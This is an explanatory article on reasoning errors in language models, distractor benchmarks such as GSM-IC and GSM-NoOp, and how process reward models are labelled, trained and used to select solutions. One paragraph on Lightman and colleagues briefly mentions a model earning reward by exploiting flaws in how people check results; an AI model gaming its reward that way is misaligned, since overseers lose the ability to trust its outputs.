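# Process reward models and adversarial fine-tuning for reliable multi-step reasoning in language models

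## Multi-step reasoning errors and the effect of irrelevant information

When a large language model reasons over many steps, one wrong step can spoil the solution, and irrelevant information in the question makes wrong steps more common. Process reward models and adversarial fine-tuning are two ways of training models to reason more reliably. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model further on inputs that make it fail, each paired with the right behaviour.

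A model given a maths problem usually writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Each line, called a step, is one inference or calculation that builds on the lines above it. Researchers call the model that writes the solution the policy, or the solver, to distinguish it from the model that scores the solution.

### Why small error rates compound

A solver that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting ten steps in a row right. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives the chance of a faultless chain as the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If that chance is *p* at every step, a chain of *t* steps succeeds with probability *pᵗ*.

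Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a chain can have before its success rate falls to one half. The result is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy of each step. This gives between 13 and 14 steps at 95% accuracy and about 69 at 99%. Because a four-point gain in step accuracy allows a chain about five times as long, improving single steps is worthwhile even when their accuracy is already high.

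The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the solver never corrects itself, but neither assumption holds well in practice. Sinha and colleagues gave models a small dictionary that paired words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer held steady, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

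In questions that need several linked facts, a wrong choice at the start can lead to a wrong answer even if the model makes no calculation errors and every later step follows from the one before. *THOR* (2026) describes this as a "locally coherent but globally wrong chain".

### Errors of arithmetic and errors of relevance

A small problem makes the difference plain:

> A bakery fills 12 trays with 6 rolls each. Five of the trays are blue. It sells 40 rolls. How many rolls are left?

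The colour of the trays doesn't affect the number of rolls left. The 12 trays hold 6 rolls each, so there are 12 × 6 = 72 rolls, and subtracting 40 leaves 32. A solver distracted by the colour first subtracts the 5 blue trays, calculating 12 − 5 = 7, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 42 − 40 = 2. All three calculations are correct, but the answer is 30 rolls too low.

A solver that ignores the colour but writes 12 × 6 = 62 and ends with 22 has made an arithmetic error, which a calculator would expose. The step 12 − 5 = 7 is correct arithmetic but an error of relevance, which a checker can find only by going back to the question and seeing that there is no reason to subtract the blue trays. The two errors can occur together. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) score the choice of path separately from the arithmetic and find that irrelevant information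 damages both.

### Kinds of distractor

A distractor is text in the prompt that is irrelevant to the correct answer but that the model may use anyway. The blue trays are one example. Other kinds of distractors affect the model in different ways.

| Kind | A version for the bakery problem |
|---|---|
| Idle sentence | The baker's cousin takes a size 39 shoe. |
| Related but unused quantity | Five of the trays are blue. |
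| Similar-looking document | A sales sheet from another branch, with its own trays and rolls. |
| Embedded second task | A pasted note asks for the days of the week in reverse order. |
| Misleading hint | A customer is sure that only 2 rolls are left. |

Related but irrelevant quantities have been studied most closely in maths problems. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) divides them into three kinds for a set of problems in Bangla. A number may belong to somebody else (the café next door fills nine trays), measure something nobody asked about (each tray weighs two kilos), or describe an event that has no effect (the baker meant to bake ten more rolls but never did). Numbers belonging to somebody else led to the highest error rates, from 46% to 94% depending on the type of model, though the rates for the other two kinds were close.

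Similar-looking documents matter most in systems that search for material and add the results to the prompt. A wrong document that closely resembles a right one is called a hard negative. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tests hard negatives alongside random documents and random chat history. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), the first tenth of the hard distractors usually caused far more than a tenth of the total loss in performance, so filtering out most of them may not solve most of the problem. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) treats quantity, similarity and interference from another task as separate factors, so a single figure for "robustness to distractors" can mix several different abilities.

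### Measuring distractor sensitivity

Most maths tests contain only the information needed for the solution, so a model that has learned to use every number in the question can do very well on them. Clean accuracy, the score on problems without distractors, therefore does not show whether a model selects the relevant numbers or uses all of them.

The remedy is to run the same problems twice, with and without the distractor. Distractor sensitivity is the loss between the two runs:

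sensitivity = clean accuracy − accuracy with distractors

The result is in percentage points. Some authors instead report the drop as a percentage of the clean score, and the two figures are easy to confuse. In *Lost in the Noise*, random chat history lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 62.5, a loss of 15.3 points. The paper reports this loss as a percentage of the clean score, which is about 20%.

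A model with low accuracy on clean problems can also appear robust to distractors, because it has few correct answers to lose. Al Nazi and colleagues report that one model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, from 26.4% to 23.2%, on one set of Bangla problems. (Their text names the model as LLaMA 3 8B, but their table shows that it is Qwen 2.5 7B.) On a second set, where the same model started at 53.9%, the same kinds of distractor lowered its accuracy by 18.1 points.

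Average accuracy can also hide changes in which problems a model solves. If a model solves 80 of 100 clean problems and 76 with distractors, it keeps 95% of its score, a ratio that *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) calls relative robustness. But it may have lost 12 problems and gained 8 others by luck. The paper therefore also reports retention, the share of problems solved clean that the model still solves with distractors, which here would be 68 out of 80, or 85%.

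*QMFOL* (2026) tested whether distractors reduce accuracy on logic problems simply by making the prompt longer. Adding twenty distractors, which took up about 600 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 26.4 points. Adding 600 tokens of empty filler instead lowered it only from 76.7% to 75.7%. For this model at least, nearly all of the drop came from the content of the distractors rather than their length.

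### Two early tests

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the first systematic test of this weakness in maths, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and created variants by adding one irrelevant sentence to each. Templates varied whether the sentence kept to the topic, whether it mentioned a character from the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. This gave 58,052 problems, of which the team used a sample of 4,000.

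The main solver was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted with one problem worked out step by step. It solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Some wrong answers did not use the irrelevant number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the question asks for the cost of a year's supply. After a sentence about a neighbour's shampoo was added, the model left out the fact that each bar lasts two months, multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96 instead of $48.

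Shi and colleagues also counted the problems that the model solved in every altered version, which came to 6% of the 100 originals. This measure is very strict, though people quote the result as a sign of collapse. The 4,000 altered problems include about 40 versions of each original, so a solver that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 13% of the problems. Errors compound across versions as they do across the steps of a long chain. The best of the study's four basic prompts, which had the model break the problem into smaller questions first, reached 18%. The paper describes this as a share of the problems the model could solve in their original form, but it is a share of all 100. The share of problems solved in their original form is 19.1%.

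Better prompting recovered part of the loss. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

The better-known test is GSM-NoOp, which first appeared in 2024. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added a clause that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

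The headline loss was 65.7 points, for Phi-3-mini. That figure starts from the full GSM8K test, however, and not from the same templates without the added clause. The matched comparison gives somewhat smaller losses:

| Model | Full GSM8K (%) | Same templates, no added clause (%) | With added clause (%) | Matched loss (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
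| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

GPT-4o and o1-preview are practically tied on GSM8K, but they differ by 14 points when one irrelevant clause is added to the problems. This is strong evidence against relying on accuracy on the unmodified problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues discuss two models that were given worked examples containing similar clauses, and neither improved. Llama 3 8B stayed at about 19%, and Phi-3-medium fell from 29.4% to 22.6%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning.

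That conclusion depends on the added clauses being truly irrelevant, but a reader could reasonably take the mention of small kiwis to mean that they should not count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this. Because the original NoOp problems were never made public, it used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each added clause was irrelevant. The large drop recurred on the unfiltered set. On the 117 problems that passed the check, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

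This is good but not conclusive evidence that ambiguity explains much of the original result. A set of 117 problems is too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Clauses that one language model readily labels irrelevant may also be easy for other models to ignore. The two models that checked the problems often disagreed, one keeping 12% of them and the other 36%. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), a separate re-analysis, found significant changes in only 8 of 20 models when names and numbers varied, but it did not cover the NoOp clauses. The blue trays are a fairer test, since nobody would think that a tray holds no rolls because it is blue. Newer models generally handle irrelevant information better, though unevenly. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open-weight models stayed accurate as irrelevant rules were added,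 but a few did not.

### Four terms from training

Prompting left a good part of the loss in place, so researchers turned to training, which changes the model itself. Four terms recur.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to imitate examples of good responses. For the bakery problem, the training example would be the question and the solution that ends in 32.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of responses. It makes the preferred response (32) more likely and the rejected one (2) less likely, relative to a reference model, which is usually a copy of the model from before this training.

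In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, the model writes its own attempts and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. Training requires only the correct answer, 32, and no written solution.

**GRPO**, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLVR. It compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer, 32, the average score is 0.75, so training makes those six more likely and the other two less likely.

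These methods combine easily. Al Nazi and colleagues began with SFT on 3,000 solutions from GPT-4.1, then ran GRPO on 3,000 questions for which they needed only the final answers. This saves labour, but a check on the final answer does not show which step went wrong. It gives the same zero to the solver that subtracted the blue trays and to the one that multiplied 12 by 6 and got 62.

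## How a process reward model is trained and how it scores a step

To score step *i* of a solution, a process reward model reads the question and all the steps up to that one, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1:

*rᵢ* = PRM(question, steps 1 to *i*)

A process reward model scores each step based on the steps before it, not the ones after. For example, the step 7 × 6 = 42 deserves a high score if a bakery fills seven trays of six, but a low score if it fills twelve. To build the model, researchers split solutions into steps, label the steps, train a scorer on the labels and choose a rule for combining its scores.

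### Splitting the solution

A line break usually marks the end of a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned their solver to write one step per line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions into steps at blank lines.

Where a solution is divided into steps matters because each step gets only one score. If a solver writes 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 × 6 = 42 in the same step, you can't tell from a low score which calculation caused it. Some methods therefore use the model's confidence to decide where steps begin and end. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach.

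### Labels from people

The early labels came from human annotators. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators a school maths problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained wrong information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". Steps before the mistake were labelled "correct", and the mistake and everything after it were labelled "incorrect". Each label therefore records whether the solution is correct up to that step. After discarding about a fifth of the data, mainly because annotators disagreed or found a problem ambiguous, the team had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

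Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built a much larger dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The labelling instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and a step that met neither definition was negative. The main text of the paper describes "neutral" differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

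Because labelling at this scale is expensive, annotators mostly labelled solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had certainly misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM replaced the annotators, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this method.

### Labels from Monte Carlo completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model called a completer. The completer receives the question and the steps so far and writes several continuations. A program then compares each final answer with the known one. The share of correct answers estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step. Estimates made from random samples in this way are called Monte Carlo estimates.

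Suppose a bakery solution begins with 12 × 6 = 72, and 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, 32. The soft label for the step is 6/8, or 0.75. The hard label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained on hard labels. Their training data had about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

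Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 0.75, the standard error of the soft label is about 0.15. The hard label is too lenient. If the completer repairs a wrong step only one time in ten, at least one of eight continuations will still succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and the step will be labeled correct.

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of successful continuations a step needed to count as correct, and the trained scorers got worse as this threshold rose. A high threshold presumably fails too many correct steps on hard problems, where the model generating the continuations often makes mistakes even after a correct step.

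Another option is to measure progress by comparing the success rate after a step with the rate before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps this way for models that write software tests. When the researchers checked 450 of these labels by hand, they corrected 46, or about 10%.

### Labels from a stronger model

A strong language model can also read a solution and label each step directly, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, labelled the same 860,000 samples twice, once by Monte Carlo completion and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on each set of labels, and two more on the published labels from Math-Shepherd and PRM800K.

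The scorers were tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions with human labels. For each solution, a scorer must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a scorer that passes everything gets zero. Plain accuracy over steps would be misleading because most steps are right. In a sample of PRM800K, *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) found errors in only 11.2% of steps, so a scorer that passed every step would be 88.8% accurate.

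| Source of labels | Training samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Stronger model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The two sets of 860,000 are the only ones that contain the same solutions, and between them the judge's labels led by 6.4 points. The human labels did best with the least data, but they cover solutions from a different solver, which may explain part of their lead.

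The team then combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error occurred, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this subset did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter model that the team released was trained on a larger set filtered in the same way and reached 73.5.

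The newest source of step labels is the router in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks ("experts"). In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that steps tended to be better when the router put more weight on its chosen experts and when that weight varied less within the step. They turned this pattern into a confidence score, which requires no known answers or judge, and trained an ordinary PRM to predict that score.

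The researchers measured the quality of steps mainly with existing PRMs, so the method may miss the same errors those models miss. They also rescaled the router's statistics within each solution, so even a flawless solution has a lowest-confidence step. The score can help choose which step to rewrite, but it is a poor measure of whether a whole solution is right.

### False positives, false negatives and two repairs

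A Monte Carlo label can be wrong in two ways because it depends on what happens after the step. It is a false positive if the completer corrects an earlier mistake. After 12 × 6 = 62, a continuation that rechecks the multiplication can still reach the correct answer, 32, and one such continuation in eight is enough for a hard label of 1. A correct step can also get a false negative because the completer makes a mistake later. If every continuation from 12 × 6 = 72 gets the subtraction wrong, the step is labeled 0.

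Eight failed subtractions in a row are unlikely in a bakery problem, but failures like this are common on hard problems. In the Qwen team's test, the scorer trained on their Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions to olympiad problems, while the scorer trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. Models also often reach correct answers to hard problems through bad reasoning. According to ProcessBench's summary on Hugging Face, over half of the correct answers at the hardest level came from flawed solutions.

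Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, reduce label noise without using a stronger model. They first measure how often the completer solves each question from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. They keep only the questions where self-confidence is high, because labels are more reliable there. SCAN uses solutions with correct answers as positive examples without checking their steps, and runs continuations only for solutions with wrong answers.

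SCAN then adjusts the labels for the completer's ability. With *c* as the share of successful continuations and *SC* as self-confidence, the adjusted label is

*y* = min(*c* / *SC*, 1)

If 3 of 8 continuations succeed on a question that the completer normally solves 80% of the time, the label is 0.375/0.8, or about 0.47. If 6 of 8 succeed, the label is about 0.94, because the completer is doing nearly as well as it normally does on that question.

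SCAN applies this soft label only to the two steps before the first step from which no continuation succeeds, and gives earlier steps an ordinary hard label. The true mistake often comes slightly before the step where every continuation fails, because the completer can correct one new error more easily than several accumulated ones.

Ding and colleagues found that 51.8% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's plain Monte Carlo annotations of ProcessBench solutions were noisy, compared with 29.4% after denoising. A scorer trained on 101,000 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer reached an F1 of 56.8, nearly the same as one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset. The method still misses errors in solutions that end in the right answer, because it does not check their steps.

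Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, treat the two kinds of error separately. To remove false positives, they use a language model to check whether each successful continuation openly revises the step under review. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. A continuation that replaces 62 with 72 would therefore no longer count in favour of 12 × 6 = 62.

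False negatives are harder to detect, because a later failure is no evidence about the earlier step. To find them, the team trains a first version of the PRM, uses it to score its own training data, and replaces any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set threshold. They repeat this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. If the PRM consistently misjudges certain kinds of steps, this process can replace correct labels with wrong ones.

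The check for revisions improved the labels only moderately. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both generator and judge, agreement with human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, so nearly a third were still wrong. The full procedure had a larger effect on the trained scorer. Its average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 31.1 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 47.0 with the check and 57.7 with relabelling as well. (These averages come from the accuracies in the paper's own table. The paper prints 30.4, 44.3 and 57.4, which don't quite match them.)

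In one of the team's examples, a solution to a factorisation problem treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final version gave it 35.8.

### Training the scorer

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one number at the end of each step. Wang and colleagues kept the original design and trained the model to predict either of two special tokens, one marking a step with potential and the other a step without. The score is the probability of the token that marks potential. Either design can score all the steps in a single pass over the solution.

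The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps, where *yᵢ* is the label and *rᵢ* the score:

*L* = −Σ [*yᵢ* ln *rᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *rᵢ*)]

For a correct step, with *y* = 1, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the score is exactly 0.75. (*Math-Shepherd* prints the formula without its minus sign, and minimising that version would train the scorer to be wrong.)

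Some teams instead minimise the squared difference (*rᵢ* − *yᵢ*)², as Deng and colleagues do for their confidence scores. Zheng and colleagues also describe a pairwise loss, which trains the model to score the better of two steps above the worse one and needs no absolute labels.

Teams differ on how to handle the steps after a solution's first mistake. Uesato and colleagues kept those steps and labelled them all incorrect. Zhang and colleagues deleted them from the training data, reasoning that their validity no longer matters. A PRM trained with those steps deleted has no examples of what follows an error, so there is little reason to trust its scores beyond that point.

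### Scorers that reason before they score

The PRMs above are classifiers, which turn a partial solution directly into a number. A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step and then scores the step in the light of that critique. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the model samples a critique *zᵢ* from the question and the steps so far, and the score depends on all three. Often the score is the model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the step is correct:

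*rᵢ* = e^(*q*_yes) / (e^(*q*_yes) + e^(*q*_no))

Here *q*_yes and *q*_no are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". If *q*_yes is 2 higher than *q*_no, the step gets a score of 0.88. Training can combine two losses, one for imitating good critiques and one for matching the step labels.

While writing the critique, the model can redo a calculation or reread the question, where it might find that the blue trays hold rolls too. This extra reasoning appears to help. In the Qwen team's comparison on ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model not specially trained as a scorer, reached an F1 of 87.9, while the team's best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, reached 78.3.

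Reasoning makes scoring slower. Ding and colleagues timed their classifier at 44 solutions per second and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of similar size, at one every two seconds on the same hardware. The reasoning model also had a lower F1, 53.4 against 59.1 for the larger version of SCAN, so reasoning doesn't make up for weak training at every model size.

A fixed program can replace the learned scorer where the rules are formal. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks whether the inputs and outputs of each step match the types its operation declares. These checks are exact and need no labels, but they catch only errors that violate the types. Subtracting trays from trays gives trays, so 12 − 5 = 7 would pass whether or not the problem calls for subtraction.

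### Estimating success or finding the first error

Classifiers and generative PRMs can both be trained to predict either whether a step is correct, using human or judge labels, or how likely a particular solver is to succeed from that step, using Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained on Monte Carlo labels is really a value model, the reinforcement learning term for a predictor of future success.

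The same step can score very differently under the two targets. On a hard problem, such as an olympiad proof, a correct first step may leave a weak solver with a 5% chance of finishing, so a value model should score it at 0.05 and a correctness model near 1. On an easy problem, a wrong step can have a high value score and a low correctness score, because a strong solver may recover from almost any mistake.

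In practice, a scorer trained only on final answers can also learn to judge individual steps. Uesato and colleagues trained one to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. Its scores agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to their dataset of school maths problems, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. It may have been easier for the model to learn to recognise correct steps than to predict when a wrong step would happen to lead to a right answer.

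### Combining the step scores

To compare whole solutions, a system has to combine each solution's step scores into one number, and the rule it uses can change which solution wins. For example, solution A has two good steps and a doubtful one, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, while solution B has four steps that each score 0.72.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.72 | B |
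| Product | 0.34 | 0.27 | A |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.72 | A |
| Last step | 0.40 | 0.72 | B |

The minimum step score rates a solution by its weakest step. The mean lets good steps make up for a bad one, which is hard to justify when a single error makes the answer wrong. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The product also penalises long solutions, because each score below 1 lowers it further.

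Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores, but using the minimum instead made little difference. When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Wang and colleagues used the minimum and cited Lightman and colleagues for it, although the earlier paper mainly used the product.

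Multiplying the step scores makes little sense when they are success estimates. Suppose a solver works correctly through a hard problem, and its chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0. The product is only 0.38, although the solution is right, because multiplying counts the early uncertainty again at every step. The last score already reflects the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human and judge labels.

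Denoising the labels may change this. With the larger version of SCAN, which also learns from Monte Carlo labels, choosing among eight solutions by their minimum score gave an average accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 68.8% for the last score. With the smaller version, the last score did better by 0.2 points. Cleaner labels may bring the scores closer to judgements of correctness, but two models are weak evidence for this.

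### How the labels treat the distracted step

The distracted bakery solution has three lines: 12 − 5 = 7, 7 × 6 = 42 and 42 − 40 = 2. The first false line depends on the wording. If the solver writes "seven trays are not blue", the first line is true. The second line is also true, because those seven trays hold 42 rolls, and the solver could still add the 30 rolls on the blue trays to reach 72. Only the last line, which gives 2 as the number of rolls left, is false. But if the solver writes "so there are seven trays of rolls", the first line is false.

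With the harmless wording, the labelling rules would treat the first line very differently. In the table, we assume that 2 of 8 continuations recover and reach 32.

| Labelling rule | Likely label for "12 − 5 = 7 trays are not blue" |
|---|---|
| First major mistake (Uesato and colleagues) | Correct, since nothing needs undoing |
| Correctness and progress (Lightman and colleagues) | Neutral, or negative if the annotator finds the step unreasonable |
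| Soft Monte Carlo label | 0.25 |
| Hard Monte Carlo label | 1 |
| Hard label with the check for revisions (Xie and colleagues) | 0 if both recoveries openly retract the step, otherwise 1 |

These entries follow from the definitions, not from measurements, but they show how easily a distracted step can pass. Even the "neutral" label does little to prevent this, because Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive. The distracted step shows up most clearly in the soft Monte Carlo label, particularly if 7 of 8 continuations succeed after 12 × 6 = 72. It becomes harder to detect as the completer improves, because a completer that always recovers gives the step a perfect score.

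SCAN's correction could also weaken the warning. If the blue trays mislead the completer half the time, its self-confidence on the question is 0.5, and the label for the distracted step doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. SCAN might also drop the question from the training data, because it selects questions on which self-confidence is high, and an effective distractor lowers self-confidence.

The grade a judge gives a step depends on the judge's instructions. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond maths, has a middle grade, "OK", for steps that are correct but unnecessary. A step in the wrong direction can still get the top grade if it "represents a logical approach". Under these instructions, a judge could give the blue-tray subtraction either grade.

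Telling a judge model to look for usefulness may not be enough, because models disagree about what is useful. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies systems that search for documents before they answer, compared its judge's labels with those of a stronger model. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is uncertain. Still, the blue trays raise a similar question about whether a step is useful.

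A trained PRM can sometimes catch a step whose arithmetic is correct but which rests on a misreading of the question. Ding and colleagues give the example of Carla, who has downloaded 40% of a 200 GB file when her computer restarts and she has to begin again. The solver calculates that 200 − 80 = 120 GB remain. The subtraction is correct, but Carla must download all 200 GB again. SCAN's scorer gave this step 3.4 out of 100, after giving the two previous steps more than 90.

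The example is encouraging, but the step also contains a contradiction, with "the remaining 160 GB" appearing just before a calculation that gives 120. The score may reflect that mismatch rather than the misreading. In a small check of 60 errors, the same team's PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors, which include unjustified steps such as subtracting the blue trays.

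## What step scores are used for and what gains they bring

A system can use step scores to choose among finished solutions, to steer a solution while the solver is writing it, or to reward the solver during training. Choosing and steering require extra computation on every question and leave the solver unchanged. Training with these rewards changes the solver, which can then work without the scorer.

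### Choosing among finished solutions

In best-of-N selection, the solver generates N solutions to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ. The PRM scores each solution by combining the scores of its steps, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-N usually beats a single answer, but this is a weak test of the scorer because best-of-N gets N attempts. A fairer baseline is majority vote, which returns the most common final answer among the same N solutions without using a scorer. The upper limit on best-of-N accuracy is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right. If a solver gets a problem right 20% of the time, eight independent attempts include a correct one 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), so a good scorer could raise accuracy well above 20%.

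Suppose a solver answers the bakery problem eight times, getting 32 three times and, because of the blue trays, 2 five times. Majority voting returns 2. If the PRM gives each correct solution 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3, best-of-N returns 32. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores behind each answer, also returns 32, by 2.4 to 1.5. But if the PRM mistakenly gives one wrong solution 0.9, best-of-N returns 2, while weighted voting still returns 32, by 2.4 to 2.1.

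### The early case for scoring steps

Lightman and colleagues used best-of-N to compare a PRM, trained on step labels, with an outcome model, trained only on whether the final answer was right. Each model chose among solutions from the same fine-tuned GPT-4. The outcome model did slightly better than a majority vote on MATH problems. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

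They repeated the test on recent exams, which the solver could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question. Over 234 questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths, the PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, the outcome model 63.5% and the majority vote 61.3%. (The paper reports 63.8% for the outcome model, which doesn't match its scores for the individual subjects.) The outcome model did worse than the majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and scored higher overall only because of the competition problems.

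The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison didn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which came from the large PRM instead of human annotators. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data they tried. Their explanation is that an outcome label marks a solution as wrong without locating the error, which adds little information on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error somewhere. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found the two kinds of supervision about equally effective on school maths, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the small amount of step data in that study.

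Lightman and colleagues also expected step supervision to make models easier to oversee. It rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, which should keep the reasoning readable, and it leaves less room for a model to earn reward by exploiting flaws in how people check results. Safety methods often reduce performance, an effect called an alignment tax. The paper argued that step supervision has a negative tax because it also improves accuracy. However, the solver was never trained against either reward model, so the experiments are good evidence that PRMs select better solutions but did not test the predicted benefits to oversight.

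### How much selection adds to a majority vote

Ding and colleagues tested SCAN and competing methods on the same sets of eight solutions. The averages below cover GSM8K, MATH, College Math and OlympiadBench. In a greedy answer, the solver always picks its most likely next token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (%) | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One greedy answer | 66.7 | 47.1 |
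| Majority vote of 8 | 68.7 | 53.2 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.1 | 55.4 |
| SCAN, larger version | 70.1 | 57.2 |
| Ceiling (any of the 8 right) | 75.7 | 65.0 |

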